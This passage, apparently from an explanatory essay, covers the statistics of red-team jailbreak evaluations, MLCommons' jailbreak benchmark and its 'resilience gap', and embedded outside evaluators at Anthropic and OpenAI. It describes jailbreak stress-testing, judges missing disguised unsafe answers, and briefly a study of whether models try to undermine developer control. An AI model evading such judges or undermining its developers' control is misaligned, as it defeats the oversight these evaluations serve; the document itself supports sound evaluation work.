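When human testers carry out the attacks, the evaluator can combine a crossover design with a mix of returning and new testers. If the returning testers succeed more often on the same release, the reason may be their experience, or it may be that better testers are more likely to come back. Random assignment accounts for this difference in skill only if the evaluator also chooses at random whom to invite back.

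Open-ended attack needs its own way of counting. Kaur points out that an expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, has run one trial and not a hundred. How much a failed campaign tells us depends on how often the same campaign would beat a weak model and a strong one. If it beats weak models 90% of the time and strong ones 10% of the time, one failure cuts the odds that the model is weak by a factor of nine:

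(1 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.1) = 1/9.

If it beats strong models 85% of the time, the factor is only 1.5. These rates are Kaur's illustrations, and real ones must come from experiments. An evaluator can estimate the first rate by running the campaign on a model with a known weakness. In a repeated evaluation, the old release can serve as that model, provided the testers don't already know which attack worked on it.

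The judge should stay frozen if possible. If it has to change, the evaluator rescores the saved responses and has people label a random sample from each release. With those labels, the earlier formula for a judge's errors can run backwards:

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

With a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.03, a measured rate of 4.7% gives a true rate of about 2%. But if the false positive rate is really 0.04, the true rate is about 0.8%. When attacks rarely succeed, the human sample therefore has to be large enough to estimate the false positive rate precisely.

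The final report should give exact counts. In nine documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one result reported with both the number of harmful outcomes and the number of trials. Even a count can be ambiguous. The model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, reported that four of 328 prompts had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Because Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, readers can estimate the share of prompts that failed at least once, but not the share of responses that were harmful.

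An exposure history can be short. An evaluator might write: "On 458 attacks new to this developer, the ASR fell from 12% to 9%. On 100 attacks from last year's round, it fell from 12% to 3%. We tested two candidate versions before this one, and half of the testers had attacked the old release." A reader can see that most of the improvement on the old attacks did not carry over to the new ones.

### How many attacks a series needs

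Kaur's sample-size formula shows how quickly this protocol uses up a bank. Suppose the model is either unsafe, with a harm rate of p, or safer, with a rate of rp, where r is less than one. Each harmless response multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by (1 − p) / (1 − rp). To reduce the odds to a fraction τ of what they were, a test with no harmful responses at all needs

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p) / (1 − rp)].

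With p = 1% and r = 0.5, each harmless response multiplies the odds by 0.99 / 0.995, or about 0.995, so it takes 458 harmless responses to cut the odds by a factor of ten. The table gives Kaur's results for a halved harm rate. The last column shows how many rounds a bank of 1,500 unexposed attacks would supply at the 1% rate.

| Shift in the odds | Harm rate 1% | Harm rate 0.1% | Harm rate 0.01% | Rounds from 1,500 attacks |
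|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 10 |
| Tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 3 |
| Hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 1 |

The size of the shift should depend on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur's rule sets τ = 1 / (L × O), where L is how many times worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a release unnecessarily, and O is the prior odds that the model is unsafe. If releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times worse and the prior odds are even, the evaluator needs a hundredfold shift, and the bank of 1,500 lasts for one round.

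Dividing a small set into several forms can leave each form with too few prompts. AdvBench, a public set, has 520 prompts. As a single form, it could support a tenfold shift at a 1% harm rate, but four forms of 130 would each fall short of the 138 prompts needed for even a twofold shift. The evaluator can't pool clean results from the four forms, because each concerns a different release. A clean run on all 520 prompts shows with 95% confidence that the harm rate is below 0.57%, while a clean run on 130 shows only that it is below about 2.3%.

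The formula also assumes that no attack succeeds and that the attacks are independent. With r = 0.5, each success roughly doubles the odds, so a single success in 458 attacks reduces the shift from tenfold to fivefold. If the attacks come in groups of ten from the same template, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the usual correction raises 458 to about 870, and the bank supplies one round instead of three. Kaur describes this correction as a rough approximation, but clustering always makes a clean result less informative.

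Comparing two releases takes far more attacks than checking one. According to Kaur, an evaluator needs about 3,679 prompts per release to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. Giving both releases the same form often reduces this number somewhat, but the bank's 1,500 attacks would probably still be too few for one comparison. By the same calculation, detecting a fall from 12% to 6% takes only about 280 attacks, so the bank would last five rounds. The protocol is therefore practical for weaknesses that testers can still exploit fairly often. For rare failures with severe consequences, Kaur argues that evaluators should rely on other kinds of evidence instead of ever larger sets of prompts.

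### What MLCommons does

MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks, follows part of this protocol. Its general safety benchmark, AILuminate, has more than 24,000 prompts per language, divided between a public practice set and a private official set. Developers can use the practice set as they like, but models are graded on the official set.

The newer jailbreak benchmark starts from 264 plain harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 topics. They come from the public practice set, though MLCommons intends to draw on the official set in future. MLCommons sent each request to eight open-weight models, first as written and then rewritten with known jailbreak methods. The methods come from published research, practitioners and community submissions, but MLCommons doesn't disclose which ones it chose or how it combined them with the requests. It tested only open-weight models partly so that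 it could control what happened to the prompts afterwards.

The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% for the plain requests to 18.65% under attack. MLCommons calls this 7.57-point difference the resilience gap. The gap averaged about 21 points for the three smaller models, which implies that the five larger ones were, on average, about as safe with the attacks as without them.

Three of the larger models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe responses under attack. They may have recognised the form of a jailbreak and refused whatever it contained. They may also have failed to understand a disguised request, or answered in a disguised form that the judge could not read. MLCommons can't yet tell these explanations apart, or rule out genuine robustness. It would be useful to test the models with harmless requests in the same jailbreak forms, because a model that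 refuses those too is reacting to the form.

The reason a model resisted an attack matters for the next round. If it resisted because it misunderstood the attack, a more capable successor may understand and comply. The score would then get worse even though the developer had not weakened any safeguard.

The judge also makes errors. On responses that people had labelled, it passed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. Those error rates can't hold for the whole benchmark, because the judge would then flag 37.9% of even a perfect model's responses. Correcting the 11.08% with the formula above gives an impossible rate of −59%. The labelled responses were evidently harder to judge than the rest, so their error rates can't be used to correct the scores. MLCommons also warns against treating the unsafe rates as precise.

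The gap can also mislead when developers have seen the plain requests. Suppose an old release gives unsafe responses to 10% of plain requests and 20% of attacks. Its developer trains the next release on the public requests, and the rates fall to 2% and 18%. The gap grows from 10 to 16 percentage points, even though the new release is safer on both. Evaluators should always report both rates alongside the gap.

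The benchmark cannot yet show progress over time. The gap was 19.8 points in an earlier version, v0.5, but MLCommons says the drop to 7.57 is not direct evidence of safer models, because the models, requests, attacks and judge all changed. Running some of the earlier models on the new form, with the new judge, would have given the two versions a common reference. The benchmark also leaves out open-ended attacks and multi-turn conversations.

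Other programmes, such as Gray Swan's contests, do include open-ended attack, and the organisers of the 2026 prompt-injection competition planned quarterly updates.

### Who holds the tests

Developers have begun to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to EconoTimes, six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. METR publishes its own findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. However, Anthropic can require redactions within agreed categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into them.

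A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four partners: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their access is narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their developers' control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out a six-week project to review selected alignment tests. Transluce may also run some of its own tests, but it can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. It says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

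Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the embedded evaluations were very narrow in scope and that only two of OpenAI's four partners seemed free to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the partners.

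These agreements mainly let outsiders examine the developer's models and tests, and do less to help an evaluator keep a bank of attacks secret. Transluce will work on devices and infrastructure that OpenAI provides, so an evaluator in its position should log any attack it runs there as exposed, unless the agreement prevents OpenAI from keeping the prompts.

Embedded access could be more useful for finding out what the developer did with old attacks. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's terms, which allow assessors to receive training data, evaluation data and model checkpoints (saved versions of a model) where their work requires it. An evaluator with this access could search the training data for attacks from earlier rounds instead of inferring their use from the scores. None of the announced projects has this purpose, and a simple search would miss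 paraphrased attacks. Access to checkpoints would also let the evaluator keep testing a release after the developer has withdrawn it.

### Secrecy and scrutiny

Keeping attacks secret protects later rounds but makes the results harder to check. The strongest argument for open tests is that outsiders have found mistakes in them. Chouldechova and colleagues could read a set of "harmful" prompts, so they could show that it included requests for dating advice. Land and Bikel found wrong labels in published benchmarks. If a private set has similar faults, its owner may never notice them. Openness also lets a second team repeat the test, and lets a developer with a bad score or a reader who suspects favouritism examine it.

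MLCommons, however, argues that developers can train on open prompts and tune their models to an open judge, which raises scores without improving robustness. Working attacks can also help people who want to misuse a model. An evaluator who keeps a form secret for too long can still release it later, but publishing it too early means it can't serve as a secret test in any future round.

The case for secrecy is therefore stronger for attacks still in use, but it doesn't extend to everything else about a test. Item counts, sampling rules and the judge's error rates reveal little about any attack, and without them nobody can interpret the score. MLCommons publishes its scoring rules and its classification of attacks but withholds the judge's instructions and component models. Whether to publish detailed descriptions of scenarios is harder to decide, since models can learn from them what a test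 looks like.

Delayed release is a compromise in which the evaluator publishes a form after retiring it, so that outsiders can look for errors and repeat the scoring. To prove that it has not altered the form in the meantime, the evaluator can publish a cryptographic hash before the round. The hash is a short code computed from the file, and any change to the file would produce a different code.

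Because of the delay, however, outsiders find mistakes only after the developer has acted on the score. Publication also exposes the attacks to every developer, and some attacks may still work on models in use. One answer is to publish a random sample first and withhold any attack that still works, giving only its topic, label and verdict. If 5% of the items on a 458-item form are faulty, a random sample of 46 has about a 91% chance of containing at least one of them. Outsiders could then estimate how common the faults are while most of the form stayed private.

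The other compromise is audited access, in which selected reviewers see the material under controlled conditions. MLCommons keeps its prompts, responses and scoring records for this purpose, and one of its member organisations has reviewed the attacks. An auditor can catch errors before anyone relies on the score. But readers have to trust the auditor, who may depend on the evaluator or the developer for access.

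METR's work at Anthropic shows how much of that trust may be needed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR could state its main conclusions about risk and disclose that there were redactions. When a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, declined to supply what had been removed. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off.

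Anthropic's reason was commercial, since the information could help other developers. That reason applies less to an independent evaluator's bank of attacks, so auditors of red-team tests should be able to disclose more. They could rescore a random sample of responses, publish the error rate, and confirm from the log that the developer had not seen the form. Their contract should also protect their right to describe what they were not allowed to see. Apollo Research secured a similar right from OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not a finding that is merely unfavourable.
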